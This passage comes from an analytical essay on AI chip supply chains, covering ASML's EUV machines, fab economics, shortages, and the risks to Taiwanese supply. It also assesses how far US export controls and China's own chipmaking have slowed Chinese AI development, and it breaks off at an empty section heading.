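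No lamp produces useful amounts of this light, so the machine has to make it from exploding tin. ASML describes a generator that fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, at 70 metres a second. Each droplet is around 30 micrometres wide, less than the width of a typical human hair. A weak laser pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, which gives the next pulse more surface to strike. That pulse is much stronger and turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Estimates of the plasma's temperature range from about 220,000°C, in an article by the trade fair Laser World of Photonics, to ASML's 500,000°C. Some of the tin atoms lose as many as 13 electrons, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, and the plasma gives off light that includes the wavelength the machine needs.

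Air and glass both absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so it has to travel from the tin to the wafer in a near-vacuum, focused by curved mirrors instead of lenses. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains that the mirrors' many thin coatings reflect light at 13.5 nanometres and filter out most other light. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light that hits them, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. This is one reason the machine needs a laser as powerful as 30 kilowatts.

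The German company Trumpf supplies the laser for ASML's machines, and Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors. Zeiss finds tiny imperfections in each mirror's surface and removes them almost molecule by molecule. A competitor would have to develop such suppliers from nothing or persuade ASML's suppliers to work with it.

A newcomer would also have to make the parts run together continuously and fast enough to be profitable. According to *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, ASML's first prototype took 23 hours to print one wafer in 2006. By 2022, a machine could print up to 200 an hour, about 4,600 times as fast. The prototype followed decades of research in American and European laboratories, and successful commercial use took another twelve years, until 2018. A newcomer would already know that the design works and could hire people who had built such a machine. Still,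 ten years looks optimistic for a company without ASML's suppliers.

The small market also deters challengers. ASML had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans 30% more in 2027 (ASML, 2026). Only a few chipmakers buy them, and they have already built their processes around ASML's equipment. A challenger would spend years and a great deal of money before its first sale, while ASML kept improving. In July 2026, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* that Intel was making processors in volume with a newer machine. Its numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55 lets it print details about 1.7 times finer than the standard EUV machines can.

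### Why so few firms make advanced chips

Even a chipmaker that could buy all the machines it wanted would need tens of billions of dollars to build a leading-edge fab. According to figures Gwern collected, which are not adjusted for inflation, a new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $5 billion in 2010 and $20 billion in 2017, and TSMC's most advanced fab for 2028 is expected to cost more than $32 billion. Costs have risen much more slowly than predicted by Rock's law, which says that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. At that rate, a fab would cost about $270 billion by 2028. But costs have still risen fast enough to drive companies out of advanced chipmaking. About twenty firms could manufacture at the 130 nm node and five at 22 or 20 nm. At 2 nm, the leaders are TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

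A high fixed cost favours the company with the most customers. If a fab costs $30 billion and its owner writes it off over five years, the cost is $6 billion a year whether or not the fab runs. An owner that sells 600,000 wafers a year has to recover $10,000 of that cost from each one. A rival with the same fab and a third of the orders has to recover $30,000. Cheap labour can't make up the difference, because wages were already less than 10% of costs in the large fabs of the early 2000s.

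Volume also teaches. In many industries, the cost of making something falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If the cost of the first unit is c₁, the cost of unit n is

c(n) = c₁ × n⁻ᵇ

where b is larger for industries that learn faster. Suppose costs fall 20% with each doubling. A company that has made nine times as many chips as its rival is about 3.2 doublings ahead, so its costs are about half as high. The real advantage is smaller because each new node partly restarts the count, which helps explain how Intel and Samsung could reach 2 nm so early.

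Much of learning to make chips is learning to reduce defects. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that have none is e^(−AD). The largest chips a lithography machine can print in one exposure cover about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of them have no defects, but with 0.2 only 20% do. For a chip of 1 square centimetre, the same increase in defects lowers the share only from 90% to 82%. An inexperienced fab is therefore at a much greater disadvantage with large AI chips than with small phone chips. Designers reduce the loss by switching off faulty sections. The processor in Sony's PlayStation 3, for instance, had eight cores but shipped with seven working.

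The knowledge that keeps defects down is spread across tens of thousands of staff at each large chipmaker and the engineers at their suppliers, and no single document contains it all. The commentary site Geopolitical Monitor attributes much of Taiwan's advantage to this kind of unwritten knowledge and to the specialised workers and suppliers who live close together there. A competitor can hire some of these people but would find it hard to recruit a whole district's workforce.

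### Gwern's argument, and the attempts to spread production

Gwern considers whether governments could delay the simulation of human brains on computers by regulating fabs, and argues that large economies of scale will keep the industry centralised for as long as possible. If big fabs made chips only slightly more cheaply than small ones, pressure on the big ones would scatter production among many small plants and hardly slow progress. Gwern thinks the savings are far larger than that, so forcing the industry to spread out would make chips more expensive and slow their improvement, which would cause some of the delay that regulators wanted.

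Since about 2022, governments have been paying and pressing chipmakers to build fabs in their countries. The United States has gone furthest. TSMC's first Arizona fab now makes 4 nm chips, and the company plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment, or about $27 billion a fab if the fabs account for all of it. TSMC had sold all of the fourth fab's capacity before construction began. It also plans to make 3 nm chips in Arizona and possibly in Japan, according to an analyst quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (LaPedus, 2026).

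Advanced fabs can operate outside Taiwan, at least for a company that already knows how to run them. But the new fabs have reduced dependence on Taiwan less than it might seem. TechSpot describes an AI chip that was made in Arizona but still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that the American government wants domestic fabs to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term. Taiwan has said that moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States is "impossible", though that is a different and probably harder target.

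Germany has done worse. Intel cancelled a €30 billion fab in Magdeburg to cut costs, and the government has since moved money from chip subsidies to roads and bridges, according to Chip Briefing's *Daily*.

These efforts support Gwern's claims about who makes chips more than those about where chips are made. Production is spreading to new countries, but mostly under the same owner, and no newcomer has joined the leading chipmakers. But the efforts don't prove that economies of scale fully explain this concentration. Taiwan also has a political reason to keep its best fabs, since other countries may be more willing to defend an island whose chips they need. And four years is a short time to judge by, since one fab takes two to four years to build.

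Gwern was less accurate about where rising costs would lead. He suspected that companies would stop building advanced fabs because they would be bad business, and he cited models in which construction ended between 2015 and 2025. But analysts quoted by LaPedus expect TSMC's capital spending to rise from under $60 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2028. AI customers were willing to pay for far more than the phone and computer makers Gwern had in mind.

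### How earlier industries recovered

Gwern's essay describes two accidents that show how differently supply can recover. On 4 July 1993, an explosion wrecked a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, that made a resin used to package memory chips. Estimates of the plant's share of the world's supply of this resin run from 60% to over 90%. Within weeks, the spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte. Large computer makers with long-term contracts expected to pay only about $30 more per machine, while small ones expected to pay $100 to $150 more.

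Yet the industry found plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week. The memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995, but it had begun before the fire, and an analyst later blamed other causes for its length. Gwern suggests that the fire had long-lasting effects, citing several years of flat memory prices, but that seems doubtful if the resin was so easy to replace.

The floods that hit Thailand in October 2011 did more lasting damage. They struck an area with a quarter of the world's hard-disk production capacity. Shipments didn't recover until September 2012, and prices took longer. Backblaze, which stores customers' backups, paid about 4 cents a gigabyte just before the floods and as much as 6 cents afterwards. The price didn't return to 4 cents until September 2013.

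Before the floods, Backblaze's costs had fallen 45% in two years. At that rate, it would have paid about 2.2 cents by September 2013, so the industry lost roughly two years of progress. Progress never sped up afterward to make up the loss. Between 2015 and 2017, the cost fell only 26%.

Gwern's forecast makes the setback look even larger, but it assumed that prices would halve every year, much faster than Backblaze's prices had been falling before the floods. He expected a dollar to buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, and it bought only 33. The floods also don't explain all of the later slowdown. Mergers had left only three disk makers, which weakened competition, and buyers were switching from desktop computers to tablets.

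AI chips are more like the disks than the resin. Chemists could replace an epoxy in a week because other companies already made alternatives, but replacing TSMC's fabs would take longer, and a newcomer would have to wait for ASML's machines. But AI customers have far more money than disk buyers had, and would probably pay for faster rebuilding.

### The shortages of 2026

AI companies are already short of chips, even though no disaster has disrupted supply. CNAS reports that electrical power was the most common limit on new computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production replaced it in 2026. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year, and customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028. Renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago, even though newer chips are much better.

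The main cause is that TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI took off. They had reasons to be careful. To be sure of getting enough chips during the pandemic, customers ordered more than they needed, and chipmakers that expanded to meet those orders lost money when the demand vanished. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. TSMC pays nearly all of a fab's cost before the fab sells anything, so it loses heavily if it builds too much. If it builds too little, much of the loss falls on its customers, because TSMC doesn't share in their sales. Stratechery calls this caution a brake on the AI boom.

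AI companies got around the limit for a while by outbidding phone makers for TSMC's existing capacity. That works only until AI takes up most of the capacity. AI compute production has been growing more than threefold a year, far faster than anyone can build fabs.

Memory supply is similarly constrained. High-bandwidth memory needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so each extra stack for an AI chip leaves less memory for phones and computers. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Analysts expect the resulting shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

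Forecasts vary on when the shortages will end. Wei said in January that he hoped supply in 2028 and 2029 would narrow the gap, but in April he spoke of meeting demand from 2027. The head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. As in 1993, small buyers suffer most. CNAS warns that high prices may shut out academic researchers. That would run against premise 3, the claim that ever more actors will be able to build superintelligence.

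### A closed strait and a possible war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 disrupted supplies that chipmaking depends on. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped, which cut off 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium. Taiwan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and fabs use helium to cool wafers.

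In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) argued that even a long closure probably wouldn't interrupt AI chip production. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total, but at average industrial prices that cost only about $3 billion, under 3% of its revenue. Its operating margins are above 50%, so it could easily pay twice as much for power. Power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production, whereas gas prices had risen about 70%. Chipmakers could outbid most other users of helium for the same reason.

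The World Economic Forum (2026) was more pessimistic, expecting higher insurance costs and tighter markets for materials to last for years, even with a ceasefire. Production figures for the following months are closer to Epoch AI's view. The ten largest contract chipmakers increased their combined revenue by 11.5% between the first and second quarters, to a record of nearly $53.5 billion, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Higher prices account for some of the increase, but TSMC also shipped more. This is less reassuring than it looks, because buyers can pay more to get a larger share of scarce gas or helium, but paying more can't replace the output of a fab that has stopped.

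A conflict over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, would be a far more serious test. Epoch AI modelled the loss of Taiwanese chips with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and estimated that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as America's. Another model, reported in Insurance Journal (2026), covers a war as a whole, including its effects on shipping and financial markets. In that model, first-year output would fall by 11% in China, 6.6% in the United States and 23% in South Korea.

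Neither estimate measures the effect on AI, where the United States may have more to lose. American developers have most of the world's AI compute and depend on Taiwan for more. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives looked for ways to cope with a disruption. They found that there were generally no good short-term options.

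The chips already in data centres would keep running, so AI development would continue, but the stock of chips would stop growing. If that stock would otherwise have tripled every year, then after three years without new chips it would be a twenty-seventh of its expected size. Fabs in Arizona, South Korea and elsewhere would supply some chips, so the real shortfall would be smaller, though still severe.

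### Who would want to use a chokepoint?

Chipmaking is concentrated enough that someone could interrupt the growth of computing power. An AI chip has to pass through every step of production, so ASML or TSMC alone could stop most of the supply by refusing to take part. But the concentration doesn't show that anyone able to interrupt growth wants to, and both companies earn their money from it. ASML is considering another 30% increase in EUV capacity for 2028, on top of the one planned for 2027, and TSMC is spending more than ever on fabs.

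The governments with power over these firms also gain from expansion. Chips make Taiwan more valuable to its allies, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that America's ability to lead in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain. The US government already restricts which chips China can buy, but it does so to stay ahead, and it wants more chips for itself. CNAS also sees the shortage as a source of American leverage, and it recommends using that leverage to direct chips to the United States and its allies, not to reduce how many are made.

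TSMC is the only company that slowed the growth of AI computing, and it did so without meaning to. It held back on spending because it feared that demand wouldn't last, then spent more once its customers persuaded it that demand was real.

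## Have export controls slowed AI development in China?

American export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power and have probably slowed them by months rather than years. The best Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones. The controls are the only large test so far of whether restricting chips restrains AI. But the US government wrote them to stay ahead of China, and American companies have remained free to develop AI as fast as they can.

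### Four years of changing rules

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, has repeatedly changed the rules since then. Every version left Chinese companies some legal way to get computing power.

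| Date | Change | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips with both fast arithmetic and fast connections | A800 and H800 chips, with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Much stricter limits on arithmetic speed | H20 chips; rented chips abroad |
| January 2025 | Licences for sales worldwide (never enforced) | No change |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 (lifted in July) | Rented chips abroad |
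| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200 chips, if both governments agree |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting out large amounts of computing power | Small rented clusters |

Nvidia kept selling to China under the 2022 rule by slowing the connections between its best chips while keeping their arithmetic speed. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year. The H800 was as fast at arithmetic as the H100. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole from November 2023, with the stated aim of making it harder for China to modernise its armed forces.

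Nvidia then designed the H20, which does arithmetic at about 15% of the speed of an H200 but reads from memory very quickly. It is poor for training, though ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million of them to Chinese buyers before April 2025, when the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export them. The administration relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

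In January 2025, President Biden's administration issued the broadest rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. It never took effect, because the Trump administration announced in May, days before the rule was due to start, that it wouldn't enforce it.

The United States loosened its controls in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse to license the H200, a powerful chip but no longer Nvidia's best. Exporters have to show that the sale won't delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. The number of units of a chip that an exporter sends to China also can't exceed half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States.

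### The limit on rented computing power

Chinese companies began renting chips abroad because BIS's 2023 rule didn't clearly ban it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't say whether this covered renting. Companies filled data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries with Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese developers. BIS now says the 2023 rule banned this all along.

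The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, removes the doubt. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company access to more than 12 million in "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equal to about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the limit as about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips.

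760 H100s are very few for training a frontier model. At 40% of full speed, they would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, a total that the largest training runs passed in 2025. BIS also adds together data centres that share work, so a developer can't escape the limit by linking several small ones. It could still rent small, unconnected clusters to run finished models.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. Data centres that were renting more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts computing that only recommends products or posts to users. The exemption could be hard to police, because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance run recommendation systems and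 also train advanced models.

Nobody knows how strictly the government will apply the rule. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls it a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. One reason is that President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned during a scandal over chips diverted to China.

### Where China gets its computing power

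About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI. These figures count chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk tried to count all the AI compute that Chinese companies could use. It measured the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed.

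| Source | Central estimate | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |

The total is about 2.8 million. A colleague who worked backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's models got almost the same number, though ChinaTalk warns that either estimate could be far off. On these figures, legal purchases and renting supplied more than three times as much compute as smuggling. American rules, at least as the government enforced them, therefore allowed most of the foreign compute that Chinese companies obtained.

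Later estimates of renting's share are lower. ChinaTalk put it at about a fifth by November. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, puts renting at 24% and smuggling at 22%, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. But rented chips matter disproportionately for frontier models, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models.

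Licensed chip sales to China seem to have had little effect so far. The Trump administration approved the export of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee data reported by Reuters. If all of them were H200s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed, they would equal about a fifth of China's compute. But China has effectively blocked H200 imports to help its own chipmakers, and many of these chips are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

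The controls have also made compute more expensive for Chinese buyers. They paid almost $18 billion for H20s with the combined arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. An H100 cost about $30,000, so the same money would have bought about 600,000 of them. The controls therefore nearly tripled the price of compute for training. The overall loss was smaller than this suggests, because the H20 is good at running models.

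### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

No one keeps a record of smuggled chips, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways and combines the results.

Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 in which chips had allegedly left their legitimate supply chains. These cases involve an estimated 282,000 H100-equivalents in total, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

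Some allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI first reduced the total. It then divided the reduced total by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and journalists discover. Its central guess for that share is 25%, which multiplies the reduced total by four. The median estimate was 530,000.

The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where reselling these chips is legal. In 2024 reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, then added about a fifth for chips that buyers had imported outside this market. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

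Both calculations are simulations that repeatedly draw a random value for each uncertain quantity and recompute the total. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the known cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

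The weakest part of the estimate is the detection rate, which Epoch AI put at anywhere from 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators find 10% of smuggling, the true total is ten times what they know about, but at 80% it is only a quarter larger. The combined interval may also be too narrow, because some of the same cases appear in both estimates, and averaging them makes the result more certain only if their errors are largely independent.

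Trade records provide separate evidence of possible chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $30,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s. That is a large amount for one route, though some of it may not be smuggled AI chips.

Enforcement has been thinly staffed. In 2025 the United States had eight export-control officers stationed abroad, and only one covered Southeast Asia. When an officer visited a warehouse there in December to check on a company's servers, the staff showed him dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, according to the indictment described in Mint. The government plans to have 20 officers by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later. More officers might make smuggling harder, but the rental rule gives small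 data centres a reason to sell chips illegally to the Chinese customers they have lost.

### How far Chinese models trail

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Epoch AI compared two models, the Chinese GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and also found a gap of six to seven months.

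The gap looks wider on a second measure, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in November 2026 the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm had just changed its tests, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing, so the scores aren't fully comparable with earlier ones.

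The best American and Chinese models score almost the same on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the leading American model had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model 1,464 (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). A 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But most people's questions aren't very hard for a model to answer. A joint American and British assessment found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was significantly worse than the newest American models at hacking, which is more demanding.

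A steady lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. If American models improve twice as fast as before, a Chinese model that is still six months behind is twice as far behind in ability. Progress at the leading American labs seems to have accelerated in 2026, so a steady lag doesn't mean that the controls have had no effect.

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and that updates would come late. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said its shortage could get worse over the next two years. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. Executives have a motive to blame American rules for their delays, but admitting to a shortage also puts off investors.

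The largest companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips and can wait a while. Smaller ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more vulnerable, because they make no profit and need new models to attract funding.

### What DeepSeek did and did not show

Critics of the controls often point to DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released a model that rivalled the best American ones and reported a training cost of $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Many observers concluded that China had caught up, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

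The $6 million covered only the final training run of the underlying model, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips, and left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek was still efficient, and it showed that a talented team could make up for much of a chip shortage with better methods. The shortage also gave the company a strong reason to look for such methods.

But DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, American chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The model's success is therefore better evidence of the gap in that rule than of how well a strict rule would work. Chips also stay useful for years, so even the stricter rule of 2023 could affect training only gradually, as rivals abroad moved to newer chips that DeepSeek couldn't legally buy.

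DeepSeek also needed chips to run its models for customers. By the summer of 2025, Chinese companies were struggling to do this, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Moonshot publicly admitted that its Kimi K2 model was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a release to avoid the same problem. Both companies publish their models for anyone to download, which helps because foreign firms with plenty of chips can run them. But it also makes it hard for the developers to earn the money they need to pay for new models.

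DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. That may be why its efficiency didn't lead to a lasting catch-up. Almost two years later, the best Chinese models are still about six months behind the best American ones.

### Did the controls cause the gap?

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, says that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment have put China at a large and growing disadvantage in compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, and that this alone would put American models about 13 months ahead.

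That figure is plausible. If effective compute at the frontier keeps growing fifteenfold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods is just over twelve months behind (ln 16 / ln 15 years).

The real gap is half as long. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones. China has denied the accusation. Other causes, such as good Chinese research and the methods that American laboratories publish, could explain some of the difference. If distillation is the main reason, Chinese developers can follow closely but would find it much harder to take the lead, because they need a better model to copy.

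By the same rough calculation, export controls have delayed AI development in China by about three months if the country would otherwise have had twice as much compute, and by about six months if it would have had four times as much. The delay would be years only if China would otherwise have had hundreds of times as much compute, which is impossible because it already has about a tenth of the world's.

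For the same reason, the new rental rule will probably have a modest effect on models. If Chinese developers lost the third of their frontier compute that they rent, they would fall only about two months further behind at that rate of progress. The six-month estimate in ChinaTalk's title refers to the lead in compute. The loss would last only until China replaced the missing chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an Institute for Progress forecast, made before the rule, that China's total would rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented. Without any rented chips, the total would still reach 6 million.

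The main rival explanation for China's shortage of compute is that its companies have less money to spend. Heffernan gives projections that the five largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, and China's major companies about $102 billion. That 7.5 to 1 ratio is close to the ratio between the two countries' shares of AI compute since 2022. China's leading AI companies also earn far less than their American competitors. So China would probably have much less compute than the United States even if Nvidia could sell it any chip.

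But the spending gap is partly a result of the controls, because a company that can't buy good chips has less reason to build data centres for them. The price of the H20 shows that Chinese companies also got less training compute for the money they spent. Both explanations can be true, and no one has measured how much of the shortage each accounts for.

Other critics accept that the controls hurt but argue that they cause little delay and push China to make its own chips. Some evidence supports this. After official sales of the H20 stopped, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. When the United States then offered the H200, China turned most of the chips away, which it might not have done if it had never lost access to American chips. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, the researcher Kyle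 Chan said that Chinese companies were focusing on efficient models and practical uses of AI, partly because they lacked compute and capital. He also described an aggressive drive for self-sufficiency in chips.

China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls, so they can at most have sped up an existing policy. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market but made it harder for them to buy the equipment they need. Whether self-reliance eventually cancels out the delay depends on how quickly those chipmakers can grow.

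MacCarthy, another critic, argued in February 2026 that the controls achieve little, partly because he thought AI progress had reached a plateau. If the leading developers had stopped advancing, China would soon catch up regardless of what chips it had. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster since about the time he wrote, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. When the leading models improve quickly, a shortage of chips leaves a developer further behind. Faster progress doesn't undermine his other argument, that the controls encourage self-reliance.

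### A policy designed to win a race

The controls are evidence against the strongest form of premise 4, which is that no one can stop the many actors who would build superintelligence. One government has kept most of the world's best chips away from its main rival for four years, despite that rival's money, talent and determination. It did this with few inspectors and rules that had large gaps. The United States might have restricted China much more tightly if it had wanted to, since it chose to license the H20 and the H200 and waited three years to stop the renting.

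That record is less encouraging about whether governments will keep to such a policy. Successive administrations tightened the rules, shelved them, relaxed them and tightened them again. Nvidia has a strong interest in selling to China and has opposed a bill that would require its chips to report their location. A government that can't hold a steady policy against a rival might find it even harder to restrain its own companies.

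The controls also slow only the country in second place, so they don't delay superintelligence if an American company builds it first. They may even hasten it. The Institute for Progress argues that when the United States exports an H200 to China, it loses more compute than China gains, because the same factory capacity could make newer chips for American buyers. If so, refusing to sell H200s to China increases the world's total compute.

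The rental rule will probably have a similar effect. Data centres in Southeast Asia that lose their Chinese customers are looking for American ones, so their chips will keep running for different developers. Aolani, a Singapore company that rents chips to ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027.

The controls may also make China try harder to develop AI. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect China's interests. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from four years of restrictions that the United States would use superintelligence against China, and that China therefore needs its own.

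Yet a lead could also make it easier for the United States to slow down. 80,000 Hours argues that China's reliance on American chips counts against the claim that America can't slow AI because China would overtake it. China's use of American models strengthens this argument. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy and might need much longer than six and a half months to catch up. They would still keep what they already had, including smuggled or stockpiled chips.

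Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a more cautious version of the argument. He says American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, so they should make that lead as large as possible. But nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down had no clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead the country would have to be.

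## Can China build its own supply of advanced AI chips?

China already makes AI chips in its own fabs, but these chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, and a shortage of memory limits how many it can make. The fabs also depend on Dutch lithography machines. China probably won't have commercial EUV machines of its own until the late 2030s. But it can make a great deal of computing power without them, which matters more to the inevitability claim than whether China catches up with Nvidia.

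### Advanced chips from older machines

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines, because the Netherlands has blocked their sale to China under American pressure. It uses the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine light through a layer of water. In one exposure, these machines can't print lines much closer together than 72 nanometres, but the closest wires on a typical 7 nm chip are about 40 nanometres apart.

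SMIC gets around this limit with multiple patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones. For example, it can print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, and then print the missing lines in the gaps. Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* reports that a Huawei phone taken apart in 2023 contained a 7 nm-class processor that SMIC had made this way. SMIC's newer process, N+3, comes closer to 5 nm.

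The extra exposures add expense and production time. The lithography expert Chris Mack told Tom's Hardware that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, so EUV is cheaper for any layer that needs four or more DUV exposures. Each new pattern also has to line up with everything already on the wafer, and small errors add up. A chip with twenty dense layers that each need four exposures instead of one goes through sixty extra exposures. If each of those ruined 1% of the chips, only 55% would survive.

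Designers can leave more space between features to allow for errors, but then each chip is larger and fewer fit on a wafer. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's 3 nm process. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7 nm chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's. Mack doubts that anyone could make 3 nm or 2 nm chips economically without EUV.

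Controls on chipmaking equipment have held SMIC several generations behind TSMC, but they haven't stopped it from expanding. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Chinese companies can still buy one model capable of 7 nm production, though a bill in the US Congress would end those sales. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, point out that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

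### Why memory limits Huawei's output

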